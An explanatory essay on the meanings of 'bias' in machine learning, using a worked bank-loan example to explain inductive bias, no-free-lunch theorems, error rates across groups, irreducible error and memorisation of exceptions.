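# Why bias in learned models cannot be fully removed, and how to limit discrimination that comes from training

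## Learned models and the meanings of bias

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule, called a model, from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. Lenders use models to decide who gets credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. People have long disputed whether such models are biased, partly because the word is ambiguous. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys how researchers use it and finds many meanings, some of which contradict each other. In machine learning, "bias" used to refer mostly to a technical property that learning depends on, but in most published research it now means social discrimination.

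### A loan model, step by step

Suppose a bank has made 10,000 loans and knows how each one ended. Each loan is an example, made up of features and a label. The features are recorded facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debts and credit history. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, which here is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The bank sets aside 1,000 loans and uses the other 9,000 as training examples.

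A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those examples into a model. It searches through a family of possible rules, for instance all rules of the form

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + …

where each choice of the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and so on gives a different rule. To compare rules, the algorithm needs a loss, a number that measures how far a rule's scores fall from the labels. A common loss squares each miss and adds up the results:

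L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the score that the rule gives borrower i, and yᵢ is that borrower's label. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss if the borrower repaid and 0.81 if the borrower defaulted. Training means looking for the numbers that make the loss small.

Under squared loss, the ideal score is the repayment rate among people with the same recorded features. If a share p of them repays and all receive the score s, the average loss is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest when s equals p. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this ideal score to a "statistical lookup table". No bank can fill in the whole table, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and most combinations never appear in the records.

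Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses that a person chooses this number and that training does not produce it. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan. Lending then pays only if p, the chance of repayment, is greater than 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 80%. So the bank approves applicants who score above 80% and refuses the rest.

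The last step is to test the rule on the 1,000 loans that the algorithm never saw. A rule could reach zero loss on the training examples by memorising them and still be useless for the next applicant. The bank wants the model to generalise, which means applying a pattern found in the training examples to cases it has not seen. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) uses credit to illustrate two ways this can fail. A model that follows its training data too closely does badly on applicants who don't resemble past borrowers. A model that is too simple may refuse people based on crude categories.

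### Four senses of one word

In the formula for the loan score, engineers call the constant b the "bias" or "bias term". In Google's example, an amusement park charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro for each hour inside, so a model of the total price has a bias of 2. A neural network, which is a model built from many such weighted sums, usually contains many of these constants but can work without them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama and Gemma among the language models without bias terms, and cites a report that leaving them out makes training more stable.

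Statisticians call an estimator (a method for calculating a quantity from a sample) biased if its average answer over all possible samples differs from the true value. Suppose half of a large population repays, coded as 1, and half does not, coded as 0. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is then 0.25. If we draw two people at random and calculate the variance of the pair, half the time they differ and the answer is 0.25, and half the time they match and the answer is 0. The average answer is 0.125, half the true value. Dividing the sum of squared distances by one instead of two removes the bias.

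Inductive bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. This definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, comes from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Suppose the bank's past borrowers earned either 20,000 or 60,000 a year. Half of those earning 20,000 repaid, as did 90% of those earning 60,000. A new applicant earns 40,000. A straight line through the two known points gives her a score of 70%, and the bank refuses her. A rule with a single jump at 30,000 fits the records just as well but gives her 90%, so the bank approves her loan. Whether she gets the loan therefore depends on which kind of rule the algorithm favours.

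The family of rules is one source of inductive bias. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, also find it in limits on the weights, in the loss, and in the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. They add that more data does not fix a bad fit between the family and the world. If the true relationship is a curve, a model restricted to straight lines will stay inaccurate however many examples it gets.

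Discriminatory bias is a tendency of a model that wrongfully disadvantages people in a protected group. This definition depends heavily on the word "wrongfully", and philosophers disagree about what makes a disadvantage wrongful. Emory and Grossman use two identical dice, both weighted to land on six, to show that the same bias can be wrongful in one use and not in another. A gambler who secretly plays with one cheats the other players, but a class cheats nobody by openly building one for an exercise in which everybody's grade rises with the number of sixes.

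In its *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out allegations against Earnest Operations, a student lender. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans took into account the average default rate associated with the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in approvals and in loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle these and other claims.

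That case also shows how different the senses of bias are. Earnest's staff had picked the model's variables and weights by hand. No algorithm had learned anything from examples, so inductive bias could not have caused the discrimination the state alleged. Conversely, a model that identifies trees from photographs needs inductive bias as much as a learned loan model does, but it disadvantages no one. Llama and Gemma have inductive bias even without the constants, because they still generalise in some ways and not in others.

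A model can lead to discrimination even if it has no estimator bias, meaning no systematic error. Hellström and colleagues describe a model meant to predict whether a bank will approve an application. If the bank's loan officers are prejudiced, a good prediction has to include their prejudice. Such a model could forecast the bank's behaviour without systematic error, and a bank that then let it make the decisions would be discriminating. Emory and Grossman write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but they use "statistical bias" broadly, to cover unrepresentative samples and faulty labels as well. The claim is false if the term means only an estimator's systematic error.

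### Groups, proxies and error rates

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. Income is not one of them. A bank that rejects everyone with a very low income treats people differently, but Hellström and colleagues point out that telling applicants apart is the whole purpose of a lending model.

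Leaving a protected attribute out of the records does not remove the information, because other recorded features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the attribute. The lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) give the example of two census tracts near Washington, DC. An observer who knows only that a person lives in the first tract can guess the person's race with 70% accuracy. In the second, an observer can tell whether a resident is white with over 90% accuracy. Features that are weak predictors individually can also be strong predictors in combination. The notes describe a study of the browsing histories of about a quarter of a million Americans, in which visits to popular websites were enough to predict a person's sex about 80% of the time.

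"Proxy" can also mean a measured quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Courts deciding whether to release a defendant want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the data record whether the police arrested the person again. The college default rate in the Earnest case could be a proxy in both senses. It stood in for the applicant's own likelihood of default, and if the state's account is right, it also tracked race.

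In this example, a protected attribute divides the borrowers of the 1,000 loans that the bank set aside into group A, with 600 people, and group B, with 400. The example uses a model that gives only two scores, 90% and 50%, to keep the table small. All of these people received loans, so the bank knows how the loans turned out. The decisions in the table are the ones the bank would have made by following the model.

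| Score and decision | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, approve | 450 | 50 | 225 | 25 |
| 50%, refuse | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, in this case repayment. It is 500 out of 600 in group A, or 83%, and 300 out of 400 in group B, or 75%.

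The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model wrongly predicts to be negative. Here that is the share of people who repaid whom the model would have rejected, which is 50 of 500 in group A (10%) and 75 of 300 in group B (25%). The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly predicts to be positive. Here that is the share of defaulters whom the model would have approved, which is 50 of 100 in group A (50%) and 25 of 100 in group B (25%). An ordinary lender can't fill in such a table for all its applicants, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

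Readers who compare studies should check which outcome each one counts as "positive". *Classification* warns that research on loan default often counts default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two error rates. Under that convention, group A would have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 50%, even though the decisions would be the same.

Overall accuracy hides most of this. The model is right about 800 of the 1,000 borrowers, but so is a rule that approves everybody, because 800 of them repaid. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, approving everybody earns 800 and loses 800, so the bank breaks even. The model's approvals earn 675 and lose 300, for a profit of 375.

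A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 70% of people given a score of 70% have the outcome. In the table, 90% of the borrowers who scored 90% repaid, and 50% of those who scored 50%. The same rates hold within each group, so a score means the same chance of repayment whichever group a borrower belongs to. This is called calibration within groups.

A score can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. If 465 of the 500 high scorers in group A had repaid and only 210 of the 250 in group B, the combined repayment rate would still be 90%, but the same score would have meant a 93% rate in group A and an 84% rate in group B. A calibrated score also does not show whether a particular borrower will repay.

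The bank's model is calibrated in both groups, but it would refuse creditworthy members of group B at two and a half times the rate for group A. The counts are not enough to determine whether that amounts to discriminatory bias.

### Two questions

Because "bias" has so many senses, an argument can begin with one and end with another. Bridewell and colleagues illustrate this with two slogans they find among AI researchers: people are algorithms, and algorithms cannot be biased. Together, the slogans imply the absurd conclusion that people cannot be biased. The second slogan is plausible only if "bias" means social prejudice and the algorithm has not yet been applied to any data, and it is plainly false if "bias" means inductive bias.

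A more common argument makes the reverse inference, that discrimination by models can't be helped because every model is biased. The premise is usually about inductive bias, or about the errors that any general rule makes, while the conclusion is about discriminatory bias. Testing the argument requires answering two separate questions. The first is which bias comes with learning from examples, whatever the data and however careful the people who train the model. The second is how much those people can reduce training-induced discrimination, which is discriminatory bias that enters through the training data, the labels or choices made in training.

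## Why a model cannot learn without inductive bias

Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defined inductive bias and argued that no learner can do without it. The argument holds even when the data is sound and the training is careful. A simple example is a lender with three questions on its application form.

### Mitchell's argument

Suppose the form asks whether the applicant has a steady job (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C). The three answers, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, give eight kinds of applicant, from 000 to 111. A rule accepts or refuses each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An experienced loan officer has accepted applicants of kinds 111 and 110 and refused 101, 011 and 000. The lender wants a model that learns the officer's rule and applies it to everyone, including the three kinds the officer has never met.

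| Applicant (A, B, C) | Officer's decision | "A and B" | "A equals B, with at least one feature present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | accept | accept | accept |
| 110 | accept | accept | accept |
| 101 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 011 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 100 | unknown | refuse | refuse |
| 010 | unknown | refuse | refuse |
| 001 | unknown | refuse | accept |

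Mitchell's argument has three premises:

1. The examples leave out at least one kind of case.
2. The learner can choose any possible rule.
3. The learner judges rules only by whether they fit the examples.

The officer's five decisions do not include 001, 010 or 100, so a rule can accept or refuse each of these cases and still fit the decisions. Eight rules fit, one for each combination of answers to the three cases. For each case, four of these rules accept and four refuse. Fit alone therefore gives a learner no grounds for either answer. The learner can decline to answer, choose at random, or choose on some other basis, which is its inductive bias.

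Each new kind of applicant the officer meets halves the number of rules that fit, but after seven kinds two rules are still left, and they disagree about the eighth. A single rule remains only once the officer has met all eight kinds, and then there are no new kinds to generalise to. The bank could not fill in its lookup table for the same reason. With fourteen yes/no questions, for example, there would be 16,384 kinds of applicant, and the bank's 9,000 training loans would miss at least 7,384 of them.

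The lender can get an answer by limiting which rules the learner may choose. Suppose it allows only conjunctions, which are rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignore the rest. With three options for each of three features, there are 27 conjunctions. One that accepts both 111 and 110 has to ignore C and can't require A or B to be absent. That leaves "A", "B", "A and B", and the rule that accepts everyone. Only "A and B" refuses both 101 and 011, so the model refuses 001. A learner that keeps all 256 rules but tries short conjunctions first would also refuse 001, while one that favours the other rule in the table would accept it.

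The loan model uses weighted scores. Four of the eight fitting rules can be written as such a score with a threshold, and all four refuse 001. If a rule of this type accepted 001, C alone would have to reach the threshold. But the officer refused 101 and 011, so A and B would each have to subtract points. Then 110 would score lower than 000, which is impossible because the officer accepted 110 and refused 000. An engineer who picks this common type of model therefore ensures that applicants with only a guarantor will be refused, without knowing anything about them.

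A preference for one rule over another need not be arbitrary. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) summarises Mitchell's view that it could come from knowledge of the subject, a liking for simplicity or awareness of how people will use the rule.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Every learner needs a preference, but two results from the 1990s, now known as no-free-lunch theorems, seem to rule out a preference that is best for every problem. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms there are "as many" possible truths for which the first has the lower expected error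 as there are for which the second does.

These results depend on counting only cases outside the training set, scoring each answer as right or wrong, and giving every possible truth the same weight. In the lender's example, the three open cases have eight possible sets of right answers. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets all three right under one of these sets, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the last. Its average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as it would average by tossing a coin.

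Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means training each one on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert concluded that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one with the most errors, does just as well when performance is averaged over all possible truths.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the theorems do not necessarily hold for other loss functions. Under squared loss, for example, a learner that gives every open case a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25 per case, while one that always commits to 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5. However, giving every applicant a score of 0.5 doesn't help a lender decide whom to accept.

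Critics have mostly attacked the equal weighting. Giving all 256 rules the same weight amounts to assuming that the officer tosses a coin for each kind of applicant. Five decisions then carry no information about the other three, so no learner can predict those three better than chance. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that it is up to Wolpert to justify the equal weighting, and that he has not.

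In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. He argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. He is right that pointing out that real problems aren't uniformly random doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, but this is a much weaker claim than that all algorithms are equally good.

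For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This weaker claim can be proved without averaging. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for learners that predict the next digit in an endless string of 0s and 1s. He quotes an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which is roughly that for any prediction method, we can build a string in which each digit is the opposite of what the method predicts. The method gets every digit wrong, even though another method with this string built in would get them all right. Some methods are still strictly better than others, but there is no best method, because for each one there is another that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases too.

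### Conservation of bias

Montañez and colleagues put a number on bias. They treat learning as a search through all possible rules for one that is good enough, and they call the good rules the target. An algorithm's bias toward a target is

bias = q − k/N

where q is the average chance that a rule the algorithm picks is in the target, N is the number of possible rules, and k is the number in the target. The average runs over the training sets the algorithm might receive. A rule drawn at random is in the target with chance k/N, so positive bias means doing better than blind luck.

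In the lender's example, N is 256, the target is a single rule, and the officer's five decisions are the only training set. A learner limited to conjunctions always picks "A and B", so its bias toward that rule is 1 − 1/256 = 255/256, and its bias toward each of the other 255 rules is −1/256. These biases sum to zero, and Montañez and colleagues prove that an algorithm's biases toward all targets of a given size always do. This is because the chances of picking the various rules must add up to one, so a higher chance for one rule leaves less for the rest.

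They conclude that bias involves trade-offs, since no algorithm can favour every target. In the example, however, the learner loses nothing by being biased against 248 of the 255 other rules, because the officer's decisions already contradict them. The bias matters only for the choice between "A and B" and the seven other rules that fit the decisions.

The theorem behind the paper's title states that an algorithm with no bias toward a target finds it no more often than random drawing does. This follows from the 2019 definition, under which the chance of success is k/N plus the bias. That definition counts everything that raises the chance of success, including what the algorithm gets from the data, so an algorithm can be biased in this sense without having inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. For example, a learner that discards the 248 contradicted rules and draws one of the remaining eight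 at random uses only fit, so it has no inductive bias. Yet it picks each of the eight with a chance of 1/8, which the 2019 definition treats as a bias of 31/256 toward each. This learner easily beats a random draw from all 256 rules, but it is still no better than a coin toss on each open case, which Mitchell's argument explains and the theorem does not.

The framework is more useful for showing how unlikely an algorithm is to succeed without bias. If k of the N possible rules are good enough, the chance of receiving a training set that gives the algorithm a success rate of at least s is at most (k/N + bias)/s. In one of the paper's examples, N is 2¹⁰⁰, k is 2¹⁰ and s is one half. Without bias, the chance is at most 2⁻⁸⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁶.

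### Is simplicity the right preference?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building real models, because real data are compressible. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A short program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 22 bits or more, so the theorems' average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over noise.

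They also present evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. Such networks are suited to patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the networks still predicted well on new rows even though neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. In another experiment, they generated short sequences with an untrained GPT-2, a language model whose weights were still random. Simple, repetitive sequences came out exponentially more often than complicated ones.

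This is good evidence that one broad preference suits many kinds of problem. It undermines the equal weighting in Wolpert's and Schaffer's theorems but does not affect Mitchell's argument, because a preference for simple patterns is itself an inductive bias. Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with a mild preference for simplicity, rather than a model specially designed for each problem.

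A rule's simplicity also depends on how one describes the cases. Suppose the lender's form recorded A, whether A equals B, and whether the applicant has any of the three features. Both rules in the table would then be conjunctions of two recorded features, so preferring conjunctions would give no reason to choose one over the other. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses a theory of universal learning based on short descriptions, argues that any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring the length of descriptions, so any method can be seen as favouring simplicity in some sense. It concludes that every learning method, including deep neural networks, needs restrictive assumptions.

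### Justifying an algorithm relative to a family of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard algorithms in a different way. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a procedure that takes in data and returns a rule. Many algorithms also need the user to supply a family of rules to choose from, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a "model". One such algorithm picks the rule in the family that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Its prediction for 001 depends on whether the user supplies conjunctions or another family.

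What one can fairly ask of this algorithm is that it do well with whatever family it receives, and there is a proof that it does. If the family contains F rules and there are n examples, the chosen rule's error rate is on average at most

√(ln F / 2n)

above that of the best rule in the family. This assumes that past and future cases come independently from the same source. With fourteen yes/no questions there are about 4.8 million conjunctions, so 9,000 loans bring the lender within 2.9 percentage points of the best one. If the family contains every possible rule, F is 2 to the power 16,384 and the limit is 79 percentage points. That guarantee is worthless, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. An algorithm that deliberately picked the rule with the most training errors would approach the worst rule in the family, so there is a clear reason to prefer the standard one.

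Even with this guarantee, the best conjunction in the family may be a poor rule for lending. Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the better guarantee for a simpler family is a reason to choose it, but that prior knowledge has to keep this push towards simplicity in check. The lender has to defend its choice with knowledge of borrowers, and that knowledge rests on earlier generalisations that also need defending. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to David Hume's question of what justifies generalising from experience at all.

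Wolpert also objects that guarantees like this one cover all cases together, including those in the training set. He argues that they imply nothing about unseen cases without an assumption about which truths are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that in practice the two error rates are often nearly the same. Whoever is right, a low average error rate is little evidence that a rule works for a rare kind of applicant. If none of 9,000 randomly drawn loans went to a 001 borrower, such borrowers probably make up less than one in 3,000 of the population. A rule could be wrong about every one of them and its error rate would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points. The guarantee can therefore hold whichever answer the rule gives for 001, which is one way a rule that is good overall can fit some people badly.

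### Large pretrained networks

A large neural network can represent an enormous range of rules, so its inductive bias is harder to find than a list of permitted conjunctions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls it a soft inductive bias because the network can express complicated solutions but favours simpler ones that fit the data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise finds that, in language models, the hard limits on what large networks can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits.

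Some of this bias exists before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) examines transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, while their weights are still random. Given random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), an untrained transformer is abnormally likely to predict the same token each time. The effect was stronger in a network with 1.2 billion weights than in a very small one.

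Developers then usually pretrain a network on a large, general dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one for the task at hand. Pretraining can change the inductive bias completely, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out how this happens in a very simple kind of network. Many different sets of weights fit the fine-tuning examples equally well, and training settles on the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for using a feature depends on how much weight the feature had after pretraining, and it is generally lower for features that mattered in pretraining. The initial weights determine how strong this effect is, and in some settings it disappears. Real networks are far more complicated, but Anguita and colleagues found that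 the same initial settings also affected how image classifiers and small transformers generalised.

If this carries over to lending, two banks could fine-tune different networks on identical loans and make different decisions about the same applicant, and the loan records alone would not explain why. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly fits a pretrained network to small artificial datasets and studies how it extends them to new cases. A lender could investigate its own network in a similar way, by fine-tuning it on the officer's five decisions and checking what it predicts for 001.

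Scale does not remove the need for inductive bias. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The preference for simple patterns also persists as networks grow. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tests transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on either the previous one or the previous three. A three-symbol rule can fit any sequence that a one-symbol rule fits, so fit alone does not favour the simpler rule. Larger transformers still favoured the simpler rule when it was sufficient, and they learned to do so faster. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

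Scale may make the choice of inductive bias less important. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the standard transformer suits different tasks. They replaced some of its fixed mathematical functions with ones tuned to a single task, then trained new networks from scratch. The new networks learned addition two to three times faster, but few of the gains carried over to other toy tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard one. Tuning helped only slightly on ordinary text and computer code, which suggests that the standard design already suits language fairly well. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between designs may vanish with more data. They also suggest that developers may need such large models partly because current designs have poor inductive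 biases. On that view, more data and computing power can make up for an ill-suited bias, but the network still has an inductive bias.

### What the argument establishes

A learner that gives definite answers about unseen cases must favour some rules over others that fit the examples equally well, unless it leaves the choice to chance. This doesn't mean it must favour any particular rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a similar mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in Hume, who reasoned that because every generalisation from experience needs some assumption, there must be one assumption that they all share. So a lender that refuses 001 cannot defend the decision by saying that learning requires bias, because accepting 001 would fit the officer's decisions just as well, and the lender could also ask the officer.

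The argument does not involve protected groups, although the separate No-Free-Fairness theorems do. If most applicants with only a guarantor were young, refusing applicants coded 001 would mainly affect young people. That effect would depend on who applies for loans, and the eight rules would still split four to four if none of those applicants were young. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the same logic with bowls of oatmeal, using temperature, colour and smell as the three features.

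## Why every learned rule has exceptions

An exception is a person for whom a rule that works well on average gives the wrong answer. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that every rule learned from data has exceptions, and that usually nobody can tell beforehand who they are. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant with only a guarantor will probably refuse some who would have repaid, but if it accepts them all, some will default.

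### The argument from averages

Developers train a model to reduce a loss that covers all the examples together, so a change that corrects the predictions for ten ordinary borrowers can count as an improvement even if it makes the predictions for nine unusual ones wrong. The usual measures of success, such as accuracy, are also averages. A rule that is right about 95% of applicants may still be wrong about the next one.

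Cen and Raghavan claim that very few important uses, if any, allow a perfect rule. This claim is empirical, but it is very plausible for predictions about what people will do, such as repay a loan or turn up in court. They also write that a rule based on averages "always makes mistakes" when people differ from each other, which is too strong if taken literally. A model can be right about everybody if the recorded features settle the outcome and the family of rules contains the right one. For example, a model could learn to work out from two dates whether an applicant is over 18.

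The bank can't list the exceptions and treat them separately, because it doesn't know which individual applicants its rule wrongly refuses. If it knew the right decision for everyone, it would not need a model. It can know roughly how many exceptions the rule has, or that they are common among applicants with only a guarantor. It can then change the rule for those applicants, but the new rule will also have exceptions.

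### Four causes

People can be exceptions to a learned rule even when the training data represents them well. Cen and Raghavan describe four causes of exceptions, starting with sampling bias, which leaves some kinds of people with too few examples. If a medical condition appears only once in a dataset, a model trained to do well on average may do badly on patients who have it. This can happen even with a perfectly representative sample, because it will contain few cases of a rare condition.

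A model's capacity is limited when the rules it can learn are too simple for the pattern. Suppose an illness is most common among the youngest and oldest patients. A model that relates risk to age by a straight line will be wrong about the risk for the young, the old or the people in between.

Distribution shift means that the people a model is used on differ from the people in its training data. Cen and Raghavan would not expect a model trained on American criminal cases to do well in the UK, where many ordinary cases would be exceptions to the American pattern.

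The last cause is unrecorded information. Suppose a computer science department admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. It may turn away a qualified applicant who studied something else but has relevant work experience, because her subject and grades look the same as those of applicants without that experience. More examples, a richer family of rules or data from the right country can reduce the first three problems, but they can't make up for information that nobody recorded.

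### Irreducible error

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records and 900 of them would repay. Another 1,000 share a different record, and 300 would repay. A rule that uses only the records has to treat everyone in a group alike, so there are four possible rules.

| Rule | Refused, would have repaid | Approved, would default | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the first set only | 300 | 100 | 400 |
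| Approve everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Refuse everyone | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Approve the second set only | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |

The best rule approves the first set and refuses the second. It is wrong about 400 of the 2,000 applicants, including 300 it refuses who would have repaid. Approving some of the second set at random would increase the number of errors, because each has a 70% chance of defaulting.

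Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible rule, given the features recorded. If a share p of the people with the same record would repay, the best rule is wrong about p or 1 − p of them, whichever is smaller. In this example, it is wrong about 10% of the first set and 30% of the second, or 20% overall. More past loans would help the bank estimate the 90% and 30% repayment rates more precisely, but would not reduce this error.

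The same rule is also the most profitable if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1, lending to the first set earns 900 and loses 400, while lending to the second would earn 300 and lose 2,800. So even a bank with sound data, careful training and no prejudice would refuse 300 creditworthy people, and it would never find out which applicants they were.

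However, the minimum of 400 applies only to the total number of mistakes. The bank could avoid all 300 mistaken refusals by approving everyone, but it would then have 700 more defaults. A lender therefore has some choice over which mistakes it makes, even though some error is irreducible.

### Can a model memorise its exceptions?

Large neural networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, including the odd ones. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they typically get 95–100% of the training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new cases right. Standard training methods can fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even after researchers replace them with random labels. This suggests that a big enough model could learn the exceptions to its rules.

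In the loan example, a rule can't separate the 300 borrowers from the other 700, because all 1,000 have the same record. Adding customer numbers to the records would tell these past borrowers apart, but it wouldn't help with the next applicant, whose number would be new.

Memorising can help when exceptions belong to a rare kind that the records do distinguish. Feldman defines how far a learning algorithm memorises the label yᵢ of example i as

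mem(i) = P(prediction is yᵢ, trained with example i) − P(prediction is yᵢ, trained without it)

The probabilities arise because training involves chance. Suppose networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

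His long-tail theory starts from the observation that a category such as "bird" mixes many subpopulations, which differ in species, angle and lighting. A few are common, but many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of all cases, so learning from the single example noticeably improves predictions for similar cases later. Others are so rare that the example hardly ever matters again. An algorithm can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, so it has to memorise both to get close to the lowest possible error.

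Rare cases also resemble label errors. Suppose one of the bank's 9,000 loans went to a deep-sea diver, and the records show that he defaulted. The default may reveal something about divers, or a clerk may have made a mistake. If the data included fifty other divers who had repaid, the entry would look suspicious, but with only one diver there is nothing to compare it with. Rare cases and label errors both score high on Feldman's measure because, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains, a model would not have predicted their labels without seeing them in training. Feldman argues that memorising a one-off label can be necessary even if it might be wrong, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label.

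Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on several image collections. The memorised examples were a mix of outliers, mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training set made the models significantly less accurate. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's success on the test image depended on having been trained on the other. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support from language tasks.

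*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) corrects Feldman's lower bound on how much accuracy an algorithm loses by not fitting its training examples. The corrected bound is valid, but its size for long-tailed data is still an open question, so Feldman's original figures are unreliable.

Memorising reduces accuracy when many labels are wrong. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple neural networks on data in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were wrong. After five passes through the data, the networks still gave the correct answer for 96% of the mislabelled examples at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest. Accuracy on new cases peaked between the third and sixth passes. The networks began to memorise the wrong labels after about ten passes, and accuracy fell as they did so.

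The effect of suppressing memorisation also depends on the amount of training data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a way of suppressing it in image models. The method improved accuracy on new images when a large share of the training set was available, but not on smaller training sets, where the models memorised more. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows mathematically that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

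None of this removes irreducible error. Feldman's main model assumes that everyone in a subpopulation has the same label, which is more realistic for bird species than for borrowers. Suppose 70% of divers would repay a loan. A model that copies the outcome of the one diver in its data would be right about the next diver 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that approves every diver would be right 70% of the time. A model also cannot memorise a kind of person who never appears in its data.

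### Do more features remove exceptions?

The bank could ask the second set of applicants for more information. Suppose a new question divides them into 400 people, of whom 240 would repay, and 600, of whom 60 would. Approving only the 400 would reduce the number of mistakes in this set from 300 to 220. However, the 400 have a 60% chance of repaying, which is below the bank's threshold of 80%. If the bank keeps that threshold, it will still refuse all 1,000 applicants, including the 300 who would repay.

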